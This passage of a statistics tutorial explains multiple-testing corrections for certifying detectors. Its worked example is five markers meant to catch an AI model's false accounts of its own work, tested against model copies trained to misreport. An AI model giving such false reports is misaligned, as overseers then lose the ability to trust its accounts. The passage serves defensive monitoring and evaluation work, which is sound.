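The general conclusion is better supported than the rejection of any particular rule. The rules' accuracy losses on the test problems had a correlation of 0.98 with their losses on the development problems, and the correlations were 0.97 and 0.94 on the two new models. When the researchers weighted all problems equally, which reduces the influence of the six AIME24 problems, still no rule passed. However, the best rule within the 1-point limit saved 9.13% of tokens, close to the required 10%, compared with 0.21% under the original weighting.

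## Correcting for many markers and many candidate thresholds

The confirmatory test described so far covers one frozen rule. The tester in the invented example has five markers, each with many possible cutoffs, and every extra test gives a bad rule another chance to pass by luck. The size of the correction depends on the claim the tester wants to make. "This detector meets the limit", "each of these markers meets the limit" and "all five markers meet the limit" need different tests, even if the tester scores the same runs for all three.

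### Combining markers into one rule

Suppose the tester flags a run whenever at least one of the five markers fires. If each marker has a false-alarm rate of 5% and their errors are independent, the probability that none fires on a control run is 0.95^5, or 77.4%. The combined rule therefore flags 22.6% of control runs, more than four times what the reviewers can handle.

Requiring more markers to fire lowers the false-alarm rate and raises the miss rate. The table also assumes that each marker independently catches half of the false accounts.

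| Flag a run if | False-alarm rate | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| one chosen marker fires | 5% | 50% |
| any of the five fires | 22.6% | 96.9% |
| at least two fire | 2.3% | 81.3% |
| at least three fire | 0.12% | 50% |
| all five fire | 0.00003% | 3.1% |

Under these assumptions, the "at least two" rule has lower rates of both errors than a single marker. Real markers tend to fire on the same runs, which makes the advantage smaller.

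The tester could also keep the any-marker rule and make each cutoff stricter. If each of the five markers has a false-alarm rate of at most 1%, the combined rate is at most 5% however the markers are related, because the chance that at least one fires never exceeds the sum of their separate chances.

The tester only needs to confirm the combined rule, not each marker separately. The combined rule has one false-alarm rate, so 59 control runs without a false alarm are enough to confirm that it is below 5%, with no correction for the number of markers. Confirming a rate below 1% for a single marker would take 299 such runs. To have a reasonable chance of passing, the combined rule needs a true false-alarm rate of about 1%, or roughly 0.2% per marker.

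### Claims about each marker and claims about all of them

A tester who publishes a verdict on each of five markers, so that other teams can choose among them, is making five claims. If all five had a true false-alarm rate of exactly 5% and independent errors, at least one would pass the 59-run test about 22% of the time. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, likewise warns that for software that reads invoices and bank statements, a separate 95% bound for each type of critical error doesn't give 95% confidence in all the bounds together.

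The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error equally among the claims. For a joint error of *δ*, *m* markers and a limit *η* on each false-alarm rate, the number of clean control runs needed is

*n* ≥ ln(*δ*/*m*) / ln(1 − *η*).

With *δ* and *η* both at 5%, this gives 59 runs for one marker and 90 for five. The same 90 runs can serve all five markers, so the correction adds 31 hours of review. The number of runs grows slowly, to 117 for 20 markers and 149 for 100.

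The tester may instead want to make only the joint claim that all five markers meet the limit. The appropriate procedure, called an intersection-union test, supports this claim only if every marker passes its own test at the ordinary 5% level. It needs no correction. If the claim is false, at least one marker exceeds the limit, and that marker has at most a 5% chance of passing its test. The tester makes the false claim only if that marker passes along with all the others, so the chance of a false claim is also at most 5%.

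Lonkar's acceptance rule has this form, since a system qualifies for automatic use only if the upper bound on every critical error rate is within its limit. The decision to accept the system therefore doesn't need the Bonferroni correction. Lonkar recommends that correction, or another joint procedure, when all the bounds must hold at once, as they should if the tester publishes them as separate results.

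An intersection-union test protects well against false claims but often rejects good markers. A marker with a true false-alarm rate of 1% passes the 59-run test only 55% of the time, so five such markers with independent errors all pass only about 5% of the time. With 153 runs and three false alarms allowed per marker, all five pass about 70% of the time. A tester who plans to make this claim should therefore calculate the chance that all the tests pass, not just the power of each test.

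*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) used an intersection-union test to study whether a language model represents options it doesn't choose. The model read a description of a small graph and picked one of two routes. The study used a probe to predict a state on the other route from the model's internal activations just before its answer. The preregistered criterion required the probe to beat each of four simpler methods, with the 95% interval for each difference entirely above zero.

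Sion opened the sealed test set once and found that the probe was right on both members of a pair of related graphs in 2.0% of 293 pairs. The probe scored higher than a method that scored 0%, about the same as two that scored about 2%, and 17 percentage points lower than one that used only features of the text and the model's choice. It passed only one of the four required comparisons, so the verdict was "not met". If the criterion had required only one comparison to pass, the verdict would have been "met", even though the probe scored below the roughly 2.8% expected from random guessing.

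### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg

When the tester makes a separate claim about each marker, they can use any of three standard procedures to decide which claims the data support. Each procedure starts with the *m* p-values sorted from smallest to largest and an error level *α*, here 5%.

- Bonferroni: certify every marker whose p-value is at most *α*/*m*.
- Holm: compare the smallest p-value with *α*/*m*, the next with *α*/(*m* − 1), and so on up to *α*. Stop at the first p-value above its limit and certify the markers before it.
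- Benjamini–Hochberg: find the largest rank *k* at which the p-value is at most *k* × *α*/*m*, and certify the markers at ranks 1 to *k*.

Suppose the tester in the example applies five frozen markers to 160 fresh control runs. For each marker, the null hypothesis is that the true false-alarm rate is at least 5%. The p-value is the probability of seeing the observed number of false alarms or fewer if the rate were exactly 5%.

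| Marker | False alarms | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom tests | 1 | 0.0026 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Judge rating | 2 | 0.0122 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| Probe score | 3 | 0.0388 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| Unsupported claims | 3 | 0.0388 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| Changed story | 6 | 0.31 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Bonferroni certifies only the phantom-tests marker. Holm also certifies the judge rating, then stops at the probe score. Benjamini–Hochberg certifies the first four markers. The probe score's p-value is above its limit of 0.030, but the fourth marker's p-value is within its limit of 0.040, and the procedure certifies every marker up to that rank.

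Bonferroni and Holm both control the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false claim. To see why Holm can use looser limits, suppose that *m*₀ of the markers truly exceed 5%. When the procedure reaches the first of these in the sorted list, all *m*₀ are still on the list, so the limit it applies is at most *α*/*m*₀. The chance that any of the *m*₀ markers has a p-value that low is at most *m*₀ × *α*/*m*₀ = *α*, however the markers are related. Holm certifies everything that Bonferroni does and sometimes more, so Bonferroni is now mainly useful for planning sample sizes and calculating simple joint bounds.

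Benjamini–Hochberg controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false claims among the claims made. A rate of 5% is an average over many studies, but if one study certifies four markers and one of those certifications is false, the share in that study is 25%. The guarantee also depends on how the tests are related.

A marker's verdict can change because of another marker's results. If the unsupported-claims marker had raised four false alarms instead of three, its p-value would have been 0.094, and Benjamini–Hochberg would have certified only the first two markers. The probe score would no longer have been certified, even though its own data were the same.

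The choice of error rate depends on how much harm one false claim would do. If a developer will use each certified marker without further checks, the tester should control the family-wise error rate. If the tester is choosing which markers to study further, a false claim wastes one study, so the false discovery rate is a better fit.

### Which tests belong in one family

All three procedures require the tester to decide which tests to group into a family. A family should include every test that could have produced the claim, even those that failed or that the tester would have reported only if they had passed. If the tester tried three wordings of the judge's instructions on the confirmatory runs, all three belong in the family. A test of whether the model sabotages code can have its own family because it leads to a separate decision.

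The tester must decide which tests belong to the family before seeing the results, because changing the family can change a verdict. Dividing five markers into five families of one removes the correction altogether. Adding tests that nobody expects to pass makes the limits stricter for the other tests.

In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) tested whether language models asked to label texts by what the text states fill gaps from memory. When a text names a famous person but gives no occupation, the correct label is "cannot determine". They explored their data on 300 of 995 public figures, then locked ten comparisons for each of three models and ran them once on the other 695. They report that 29 of the 30 comparisons were confirmed after Holm's correction over all 30 tests.

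That count includes many predictions of no effect. Only 11 of the 30 tests have a listed prediction of an effect in a particular direction, and ten of those passed. For ten others, the prediction was no effect for Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Wang and Song count these as confirmed because their adjusted p-values were 1.00. But a high p-value doesn't show that an effect is absent. Holm's correction also tends to raise p-values more in a larger family, so adding tests makes this kind of confirmation easier. To confirm that an effect is negligible, a tester should show that its confidence interval lies within a narrow range around zero.

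The only test reported as unconfirmed concerned GPT-5.6 Luna, which gave job applicants higher leadership ratings when they had a famous person's name. The test's original p-value, about 0.007, was the 11th smallest of 30, so the Holm correction multiplied it by 20, giving an adjusted p-value of 0.14. In a family of only the 11 directional predictions, it would have been the largest p-value and would have passed, because the limit for the largest is 0.05. Either family is defensible if the researchers choose it before the test.

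The held-out data also gave a smaller estimate of the effect, 0.15 points on a ten-point scale compared with 0.36 in the exploratory data. Correcting for multiple tests changes the verdict but not the estimate, so the tester also needs the held-out figure.

### Requiring a minimum effect

With enough data, even a trivial effect can pass a corrected test. Suppose a marker flags 6% of 10,000 false accounts, when a worthless marker would flag 5%. The p-value is a few in a million, low enough to pass a Bonferroni correction over thousands of tests, but the marker misses 94% of false accounts. A tester can prevent this by setting both a minimum effect size and a limit on the p-value in advance.

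Panossian (2026), in *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM builds from it?*, registered both a p-value limit and a minimum effect size. The trial tested whether two language models produce more similar programs from a theory when it is written as explicit instructions instead of connected prose. It had 20 tests, so the Bonferroni limit was 0.05/20 = 0.0025. Only one test had a p-value below that limit, and it measured how much closer the two models' programs became. For the same comparison, a second scoring method based on ranks gave a p-value of 0.028 and an effect about a tenth as large, which was below the registered minimum.

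If the format made no difference, there would be at most a 5% chance that any of the 20 tests would clear the Bonferroni limit. So there is some evidence of an effect, but its size depends on the scoring method, and Panossian had registered no reason to prefer either method. The plan avoided a dispute about this by requiring a pass under both methods. It also required success on many other criteria at both stages of the trial. Only 19 of 108 checks passed, so the overall verdict of "not supported" doesn't depend on this comparison.

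Support required every criterion to pass, so the verdict was protected against false positives as an intersection-union test, even without the Bonferroni limit. The correction helps readers judge individual results, since they might otherwise pick one out of the 20 and treat it as a discovery.

### Testing many candidate cutoffs

The same procedures can choose a cutoff. Up to now, the tester has frozen one cutoff before seeing the held-out data, and has often had to guess how strict it should be. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Learn then Test*, describe a method that tests many candidates on the same data and keeps a guarantee for whichever one the tester selects. It works as follows:

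1. List the candidate cutoffs before seeing the data reserved for testing them.
2. For each cutoff, set up the null hypothesis that its true error rate is above the limit.
3. Calculate a valid p-value for each null hypothesis.
4. Apply a procedure that controls the family-wise error rate, such as Bonferroni or Holm.
5. Choose any cutoff whose null hypothesis the procedure rejects. If it rejects none, report that no cutoff is certified.

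With a family-wise error rate of 5%, all the certified cutoffs meet the limit with at least 95% probability. The tester can therefore use the same data to choose the certified cutoff with the most detections. This guarantee covers only the error rate in the null hypothesis, so the measured hit rate of the chosen cutoff may still be too high.

A p-value is valid if, when the null hypothesis is true, it falls below any level *u* with probability at most *u*. Some valid p-values are much less sensitive than others. Suppose that a rule makes 4 errors in 200 cases, an observed rate of 2%, and the limit is 10%. Hoeffding's bound, which works for any loss between 0 and 1, gives

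exp(−2 × 200 × (0.10 − 0.02)²) = exp(−2.56) ≈ 0.077,

so the rule fails even without a correction. The exact binomial probability of 4 or fewer errors in 200, if the true rate is 10%, is about 0.000008. That would pass a Bonferroni correction over more than 5,000 candidates. Angelopoulos and colleagues combine a sharper form of Hoeffding's bound with another inequality, which gives about 0.00002. Their version is useful for graded losses, such as the fraction of a report's statements that are wrong. For errors that either occur or don't, the tester should use the exact binomial.

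Correcting for multiple tests does not fix an invalid p-value. In a follow-up experiment, Sion at first counted a pair of graphs as a success if the probe was right on both, and assumed that guessing would succeed 25% of the time. But the correct answer switched between the two graphs, so a probe that tended to give opposite answers could succeed up to 50% of the time by chance. In a simulation of such a probe, the test produced a false positive every time. Sion found the error before collecting the model's activations and replaced the test with one based on accuracy for single graphs.

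### Testing cutoffs in a fixed order

Raising the cutoff on a marker can only lower its false-alarm rate, so the tester knows in advance which candidates are safest. Unlike Bonferroni and Holm, fixed-sequence testing uses this ordering. It tests the cutoffs from strictest to loosest, each at the full 5% level, and stops at the first failure.

The procedure needs no correction because the tester stops at the first cutoff that fails its test. A false claim can therefore occur only if the first cutoff in the order that truly exceeds the limit passes its test, which happens at most 5% of the time.

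In the example, suppose that the tester uses the 160 control runs to choose a cutoff for the judge rating alone.

| Flag ratings above | False alarms | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Fixed sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 0 | 0.0003 | Certified | Certified | Certified |
| 90 | 1 | 0.0026 | Certified | Certified | Certified |
| 85 | 2 | 0.0122 | No | Certified | Certified |
| 80 | 3 | 0.0388 | No | No | Certified |
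| 75 | 5 | 0.18 | No | No | No |

The loosest certified cutoff is 90 with Bonferroni, 85 with Holm and 80 with the fixed sequence. In the exploratory data, a cutoff of 85 detected 8 of the 20 false accounts and a cutoff of 80 detected 11, so the choice of procedure can affect detection as much as a modest improvement in the marker.

A fixed sequence works badly if the order is wrong, because one early failure ends the test. This is a risk when the error rate doesn't rise or fall steadily with the cutoff, or when the candidates differ in several ways. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest starting at several points in the sequence and dividing the 5% among them. They also describe graphical testing, which gives each candidate a share of the 5% and passes a certified candidate's share to others according to a preset plan. With two markers, for example, the tester could give 2.5% to the strictest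 cutoff on each marker. Each certified cutoff would pass its share to the next one on the same marker. Once all of a marker's cutoffs were certified, its share would go to the other marker.

The same principle can set the order for testing different kinds of claims. Sion planned three further tests, to be run only if the main test passed. They would check whether the probe recovered the order of states along the path, and whether it worked with renamed states and with reordered rules. The main test failed, so Sion didn't run them.

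### Narrowing the candidates before the test

Combining markers quickly produces more candidates than the data can support. With ten possible cutoffs for each of five markers, the any-marker rule has 100,000 versions. Under Bonferroni, certifying any one of them would take 283 control runs without a false alarm, so none could pass on the tester's 160. The versions also have no obvious order of strictness, because one can be stricter than another on the probe score but looser on the judge rating.

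*Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) presents Pareto testing as a way to make language models run faster without losing too much accuracy. The method uses part of the data to choose the order in which to test the settings. The tester first finds the Pareto-optimal settings, those where no alternative improves on one measure without doing worse on another. On the same part of the data, the tester calculates a p-value for each of these settings and sorts them from smallest to largest. These p-values only set the order, and the tester then runs a fixed-sequence test on the rest of the data.

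The method can impose several limits at once. If the false-alarm rate must be below 5% and the miss rate below 60%, the tester calculates one p-value for each limit and uses the larger. This is an intersection-union test within each setting, so testing two limits needs no further correction. But the method leaves fewer runs for the final test. In the example, splitting the 160 control runs evenly would leave 80 for testing, and even one false alarm would be too many (p = 0.086). Pareto testing is therefore more suitable for testers with several hundred runs.

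*StepCOPS* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) gives each candidate its own threshold. The method selects one of 24 language-model configurations by how well it performs on its worst responses, as scored by a panel of AI judges. On 4,000 prompts, it proposes a floor for each configuration, set so that 7.5% of the scores lie below it. On 2,500 fresh prompts, it tests whether the true share of scores below that floor is less than 10%. The gap between 7.5% and 10% leaves some room for error. Holm's procedure then determines which floors to certify, and the user deploys the configuration with the highest certified floor.

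In their worked example, Holm changes the decision. The tenth-smallest p-value was 0.002885, from a configuration with 209 of 2,500 scores below its floor. Bonferroni would have certified only nine configurations, because its limit was 0.05/24 = 0.002083. Holm's limit had risen to 0.05/15 = 0.003333 by the tenth test, so the tenth configuration passed. It was then selected because it had the highest floor.

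Shihab and colleagues report that over 500 trials, Holm certified an average of 10.8 configurations and Bonferroni 7.4. These averages are hard to reconcile with the method as described. If the prompts are independent, the true share of scores below a proposed floor should be within about a percentage point of 7.5%. Nearly every floor would then be valid before the test, and about 21 of the 24 should pass even with Bonferroni. Yet fewer than half were certified on average, and 4% of the trials certified at least one invalid floor. Scores that weren't independent might explain this, but then the guarantee wouldn't apply. The size of Holm's improvement is therefore uncertain, though the worked example and the proof that Holm never certifies less than Bonferroni don't depend on these trials.

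### Whether exploratory tests need correction

Researchers disagree about whether to correct the tests they run while exploring. Opponents argue that an exploratory result is only a lead, and they would rather waste one confirmatory test on a false lead than risk missing a useful marker that nobody looks at again. They also point out that exploration rarely has a clear family of tests to correct for, since researchers look at plots, drop ideas and invent new ones without counting them. A correction based only on the recorded tests would be too small by an unknown amount.

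Those in favour reply that people seldom treat exploratory results as mere leads. Results that look significant end up in abstracts and influence decisions, often before anyone has confirmed them. False leads also use up held-out runs and reviewers' time. They make the confirmatory family larger too, which means stricter limits for the good markers.

Suppose the tester screens 40 markers, at cutoffs set beforehand, on 20 runs with false accounts. Thirty-five of the markers are worthless and each flag 5% of runs, while the other five are useful and each flag 30%. A marker needs to flag at least 4 of the 20 runs without a correction, as before, and at least 6 with a Bonferroni correction for 40 tests.

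| | Useful markers kept (of 5) | Worthless markers kept (of 35) |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 4.5 | 0.6 |
| Bonferroni | 2.9 | 0.01 |

On average, the correction removes 1.6 useful markers and 0.6 worthless ones. Keeping a worthless marker adds little work here, since testing six markers instead of five raises the number of clean control runs needed from 90 to 94. The tester should therefore screen without the correction if a confirmatory test on new data will follow.

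The balance is different if no confirmatory test will follow, or if readers will see the exploratory results as findings. Wang and Song make a reasonable compromise by using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure for exploratory comparisons and Holm for the locked ones. But they report in their abstract that famous names raised leadership ratings by 0.22 points in one model and 0.28 in another, without mentioning that the 0.22 effect failed confirmation. That estimate also pools the exploratory and held-out data, and the held-out data alone give 0.15. A correction wouldn't have prevented this, because the problem is how the abstract presents the result. Labelling each result as exploratory or confirmed, and stating how many comparisons the researchers tried, would help readers more than an adjusted p-value.

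## What correlated markers change

The five markers in the invented example score the same runs, so one unusual run can distort several of their scores at once. The resulting correlation makes the usual corrections for multiple tests stricter than they need to be. It also makes agreement among the markers weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

### Why markers correlate

Markers that use the same material or the same grader share its flaws and biases. The tester calculates both unsupported claims and phantom tests from the log, so a gap in the log can raise both on an honest run. If one judge model gives the judge rating and also counts the details that change in a second account, a report in a style it rates harshly may score high on both. *Responsiveness of epigenetic aging biomarkers to longevity interventions in humans* describes a similar case in biology. Several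 "clocks" estimate biological age from chemical marks on DNA, and their results correlate because they often use the same sites and detect similar signals.

Scores on different capability tests are correlated partly because they all depend on general ability. A model that has improved at most things will score higher on several tests of dangerous skills, so five crossed thresholds may reflect a single improvement. Related models also tend to agree with each other. Models from one developer often share training data, and some developers train one model on another's output, so three such models used as judges may all make the same mistake.

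Good markers also correlate because they detect the same behaviour. Suppose two markers have independent errors and bell-curve scores, and each catches half of the false accounts at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Their scores will still correlate at about 0.40 across 20 false accounts and 20 controls, because both tend to be higher on the false accounts. To find out whether markers share false alarms, the tester should calculate the correlation among the control runs alone.

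### The standard corrections under dependence

Bonferroni and Holm remain valid however the markers are related. *A Comparison of Methods for Gene-Based Testing That Account for Linkage Disequilibrium* (Cinar and Viechtbauer, 2022) points out that many people wrongly believe Bonferroni requires independent tests.

Correlation makes Bonferroni stricter than necessary. Suppose none of the five markers carries any information, and their test statistics follow bell curves with every pair correlated at 0.8. With a limit of 1% for each one-sided test, the chance of at least one false claim is about 2.8%. It would be 4.9% for independent markers and 1% for five copies of the same marker. A tester who accepts a 5% chance could therefore use looser limits and certify more good markers.

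Benjamini–Hochberg requires stronger assumptions than Bonferroni and Holm. It controls the false discovery rate if the tests are independent or have a property called positive regression dependence. Roughly, this means that a higher p-value for a worthless marker never makes the other p-values tend to be lower. One-sided tests on normally distributed test statistics have this property if none of the correlations is negative. The five markers probably meet this condition, but report length could make two of them negatively correlated. Longer reports contain more statements and more test results, which might lower the share of unsupported claims while raising the number of phantom tests.

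The Benjamini–Yekutieli version works under any dependence, but it divides every limit by

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*m*.

The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure divides each Benjamini–Hochberg limit by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, where m is the number of tests. This sum is about 2.3 for five tests, 3.6 for 20 and 5.2 for 100. When the tester applied five frozen markers to 160 control runs, four passed under Benjamini–Hochberg. The Benjamini–Yekutieli limits for the same p-values are 0.0044, 0.0088, 0.0131, 0.0175 and 0.0219, so only the phantom-tests marker passes. Two markers passed under Holm, even though it gives a stronger guarantee and also works under any dependence. A tester who has only a few markers and doubts the positive-dependence condition should usually prefer Holm.

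Correlation also makes false discoveries occur together. If all five markers are worthless and perfectly correlated, Benjamini–Hochberg produces no false discoveries in 95% of studies and five in each of the rest. The false discovery rate is the intended 5%, but every discovery in those remaining studies is false.

### The effective number of tests

Geneticists often test thousands of correlated genetic variants, and they have tried to reduce this excess strictness by estimating an effective number of tests. Halle, Djurovic and colleagues (2016), in *Is the familywise error rate in genomics controlled*, define it as

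*M* = ln(1 − *α*) / ln(1 − *a*),

where *α* is the family-wise error rate and *a* the limit for each p-value. It is the number of independent tests that would produce the same error rate at the same limit. In practice, researchers estimate *M* from the correlations and then calculate the limit from it.

The estimates use the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, which measure how much of the markers' variation lies along each of several uncorrelated directions. With five markers, the eigenvalues add up to 5. If every pair correlates at 0.8, the eigenvalue for the variation all five share is 1 + 4 × 0.8 = 4.2, and the other four are 0.2 each.

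Nyholt's formula uses the variance of the eigenvalues, which is 3.2 here:

*M* = 1 + (*m* − 1) × (1 − variance/*m*) = 1 + 4 × (1 − 0.64) = 2.44.

Li and Ji's formula counts 1 for each eigenvalue of at least 1 and adds the fractional part of every eigenvalue. The large eigenvalue contributes 1.2 and the small ones 0.2 each, so *M* is 2.0. Galwey's formula squares the sum of the eigenvalues' square roots and divides the result by the sum of the eigenvalues, which gives 2.95.

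For bell-curve statistics, numerical integration shows the error rates that these limits would really produce.

| Method | Effective number | Limit for each p-value | True family-wise error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 5 (no reduction) | 1.0% | 2.8% |
| Galwey | 2.95 | 1.7% | 4.6% |
| Exact calculation | 2.67 | 1.9% | 5.0% |
| Nyholt | 2.44 | 2.1% | 5.4% |
| Li and Ji | 2.0 | 2.5% | 6.4% |

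If five markers each have a variance of 1 and every pair has a correlation of 0.8, their average has a variance of (1 + 4 × 0.8)/5 = 0.84. This makes it as precise as an average of 5/4.2, or about 1.2, independent markers. Averaging doesn't remove the noise that all the markers share, so even a thousand of them would be only as precise as about 1.25 independent ones.

The effective number of tests depends on how often the most extreme of the five results is extreme by chance, and even small differences between markers make that more likely. The figure of 1.2 measures how much averaging reduces noise. Using it to correct for multiple tests would give a limit of 4.2% per marker and a family-wise error rate of about 10%.

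Nyholt's and Li and Ji's formulas are approximations without a general guarantee. In both, *M* doesn't depend on the error rate the tester wants, but the correct value in the example rises from 2.7 at a 5% family-wise error rate to 3.1 at 1%. For five equally correlated markers, Li and Ji's *M* also drops abruptly, from 3.0 at a correlation of 0.74 to 2.0 at 0.75.

Halle and colleagues tested the formulas on 1,000 neighbouring genetic variants from a study of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. The correct effective number was about 702. Li and Ji's formula gave 424 and an error rate of 7.8%, and Galwey's gave about 397 and 8.3%. Nyholt's gave about 994, which made the test too strict. In an artificial case with 100 independent blocks of ten variants, Nyholt's formula gave 996 and an error rate of 4.0% when Halle and colleagues applied it to all the variants at once. When they applied it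 to each block and added the results, it gave 559 and an error rate of 6.9%.

Other results are more favourable. In *Estimating Genome-Wide Significance for Whole-Genome Sequencing Studies*, Li and Ji's estimate agreed well with simulations. Cinar and Viechtbauer simulated tests on 30,910 genes and found that Bonferroni with Li and Ji's estimate had the right error rate on average, but a rate well above 5% for some genes. A tester with only one family of five markers therefore can't rely on that average.

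A small sample adds further uncertainty. If two markers correlate at 0.8 on 20 control runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true correlation is about 0.55 to 0.92. If every pair of markers had the same true correlation, that interval would put Nyholt's number between 1.6 and 3.8.

The tester must also use the correlation between the test statistics, which can be much lower than the correlation between the scores. Suppose two markers' scores correlate at 0.8 on control runs, and each marker flags the top 5%. Each marker then flags only about half of the controls that the other flags, and the correlation between the flags is about 0.47. For tests that count false alarms, Nyholt's number is then about 4.1 instead of 2.44, so the tester gains little over Bonferroni.

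### Shuffling the labels

The permutation method that Westfall and Young proposed in 1993 accounts for the correlation without estimating an effective number. Suppose the tester wants to know which markers can tell false accounts from honest ones, and has fresh runs of both kinds on separate tasks. With cutoffs fixed in advance, the tester does the following:

1. Calculate the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate for each marker.
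2. Shuffle the labels "false account" and "control" among the runs, but keep each run's five scores together.
3. Recalculate the five differences using the shuffled labels, and record only the largest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 9,999.
5. For each marker, count the shuffles in which the largest difference was at least as large as that marker's real difference. Add 1 to the count and divide by 10,000 to get the adjusted p-value.
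6. Certify the markers whose adjusted p-value is at most 0.05.

Shuffling breaks the link between labels and scores, so any difference in step 3 is due to chance. Keeping each run's scores together preserves the correlation between markers. If the tester shuffled the labels separately for each marker, the differences would become independent and the method would be about as strict as Bonferroni.

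Suppose the judge rating's difference reaches its real value in 119 of the 9,999 shuffles. Its ordinary p-value is 0.012, and the Bonferroni correction multiplies this by five to get 0.06, so the marker fails. If the largest of the five differences reaches that value in 329 shuffles, the adjusted p-value is 0.033 and the marker passes.

Markers that flag more runs can have larger differences by chance, and would then dominate step 3. To prevent this, the tester can convert each difference to a p-value and record the smallest. *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall–Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence* (Meinshausen, Maathuis and Bühlmann, 2011) proves that, as the number of tests grows, the limit from this version becomes almost as loose as the best possible single limit. The proof assumes that the tests fall into many small independent blocks and that few markers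 have real effects. It doesn't show that the method is optimal for five markers, but the method can still be valid for so few.

Shuffling the labels is always valid if no marker carries information, because the labels are then interchangeable. If some markers are informative, shuffling requires a further condition, such as that the joint behavior of the uninformative markers is the same whether or not the others are informative. Meinshausen and colleagues show that this condition holds when each marker's p-value depends only on the labels and that marker's own scores.

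Several common situations make shuffling invalid or change what it tests:

- The data contain several runs of the same task. The tester must then shuffle in a way that respects the groups. For medical trials that assign whole clinics or villages to a treatment, *Permutation‐based multiple testing corrections for P‐values and confidence intervals* recommends using only the divisions that the original randomisation could have produced.
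- The false accounts come from harder tasks than the controls. A marker of difficulty would then pass as a marker of false accounts. The tester should shuffle only among tasks of similar difficulty.
- The tester chose the cutoffs or trained the probe on the same runs. Every shuffle must then repeat those steps. The same principle underlies *Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment*, which applies the smallest-p-value method to the different analyses a researcher might run on one dataset.
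- The claim concerns a limit on the false-alarm rate. Shuffling tests whether a marker carries information, so it can't show that the false-alarm rate is below 5%.

A more serious problem with the example is that all the false accounts come from one copy of the model and all the controls from another. Shuffling the runs can show that a marker distinguishes these two copies, but not that it would distinguish other copies trained to misreport from honest ones. For that, the tester needs several copies of each kind and must shuffle the labels of whole copies. With three of each, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, so the p-value can't be below 0.05. With four of each, there are 70 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.014.

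### Giving each item the same random weight

A multiplier bootstrap can produce confidence bounds for all five markers without shuffling labels. Zhang and colleagues use one in SIREN, where each benchmark item gets a random weight that applies to every system and tuning budget. The same approach works for markers:

1. Calculate each marker's average over *n* runs on different tasks, and each run's deviation from that average.
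2. Draw one random weight for each run from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
3. For each marker, multiply every run's deviation by the run's weight, add up the products, and divide the total by √*n* times the marker's standard deviation.
4. Record the largest of the five results.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 thousands of times and find the value that the largest result exceeds in 5% of repetitions.

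The critical value is the number of standard errors to add to each marker's average so that the upper bounds hold for all five markers at once. If every pair of markers correlates at 0.8, it is about 2.07, compared with 2.33 under Bonferroni and 1.64 without correction. Giving all of a run's scores the same weight preserves the correlation between markers, which separate weights would remove.

The bootstrap needs a reasonably large sample and, like the bell-curve approximation, fails when no control run triggers a false alarm. Exact binomial bounds with a Bonferroni correction are safer for false-alarm rates near 5% and samples of 59 to 160 runs.

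### Correlated observations

Correlated markers make a Bonferroni correction too strict, but correlated observations, such as repeated runs of one task, make the p-values themselves too small. This can cause false claims even when the tester uses only one marker, and correcting for the number of markers doesn't fix it.

Schessl (2026), in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, studied this problem in conversations with language models. Each turn in a conversation depends on the turns before it, so measurements of neighbouring turns tend to be similar. If *ρ* is the correlation between neighbouring turns and it fades steadily with distance, *n* turns are worth about

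*n* × (1 − *ρ*) / (1 + *ρ*)

independent ones. With *ρ* at 0.8, 200 turns are worth about 22. A correlation of 0.15 between a marker and a label would have a p-value of 0.034 if the turns were independent, but 0.51 after the correction.

The April 2026 study covers 202 conversations between five German-speaking users and four chatbots, with 11,639 pairs of user and model turns. A language model labelled the turns for manipulation and two related behaviours, and Schessl tested 66 markers against the labels. After the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, 81 associations were significant. Schessl also applied the formula above and a bootstrap that kept related turns together by resampling whole conversations 2,000 times. Only 47 associations passed both checks.

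Schessl checked whether this correction predicts replication by repeating the analysis on 152 exploratory conversations and testing the findings on 50 held-out ones. A finding counted as replicated if it had the same direction and was significant after the cluster correction.

| Result in the exploratory conversations | Findings | Replicated |
|---|---|---|
| Survived the cluster correction | 44 | 25 (57%) |
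| Significant only before the correction | 30 | 9 (30%) |

This supports correcting for related turns, but the comparison is weaker than it looks. Findings with larger effects are more likely both to survive any stricter test and to replicate, so lowering the p-value limit alone might have predicted replication as well. The 74 findings also come from related markers in the same conversations, so they are not independent.

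Schessl goes too far in describing associations that fail the correction as artefacts. Failing the correction means that the evidence is too weak, and some of these associations are probably real. Chance alone would make about one of the 30 uncorrected findings replicate, but nine did. The correction may be too lenient in one respect, because it treats conversations as independent even though they all came from five people.

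The median effect was 23% smaller in the held-out conversations. Optimism may explain part of this drop, but the data also changed. The share of turns labelled manipulative fell from 29% to 9%, and a marker's correlation with a yes/no label gets weaker as the label becomes rarer. For a small effect, the correlation is roughly proportional to √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of turns with the label. The fall in *p* alone would reduce correlations with the manipulation label by about 37%, so the 23% is not a reliable measure of optimism.

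### How much agreement between markers proves

If all five markers flag a run, they provide less evidence when they are correlated than when they are independent. The table shows how large the difference is when each marker has a false-alarm rate of 5% and catches half of the false accounts. The last row assumes that marker scores follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.8 within each group of runs.

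| What the tester sees | Chance on a control run | Chance on a false account | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chosen marker fires | 5% | 50% | 10 |
| All five fire, independent errors | 0.00003% | 3.1% | 100,000 |
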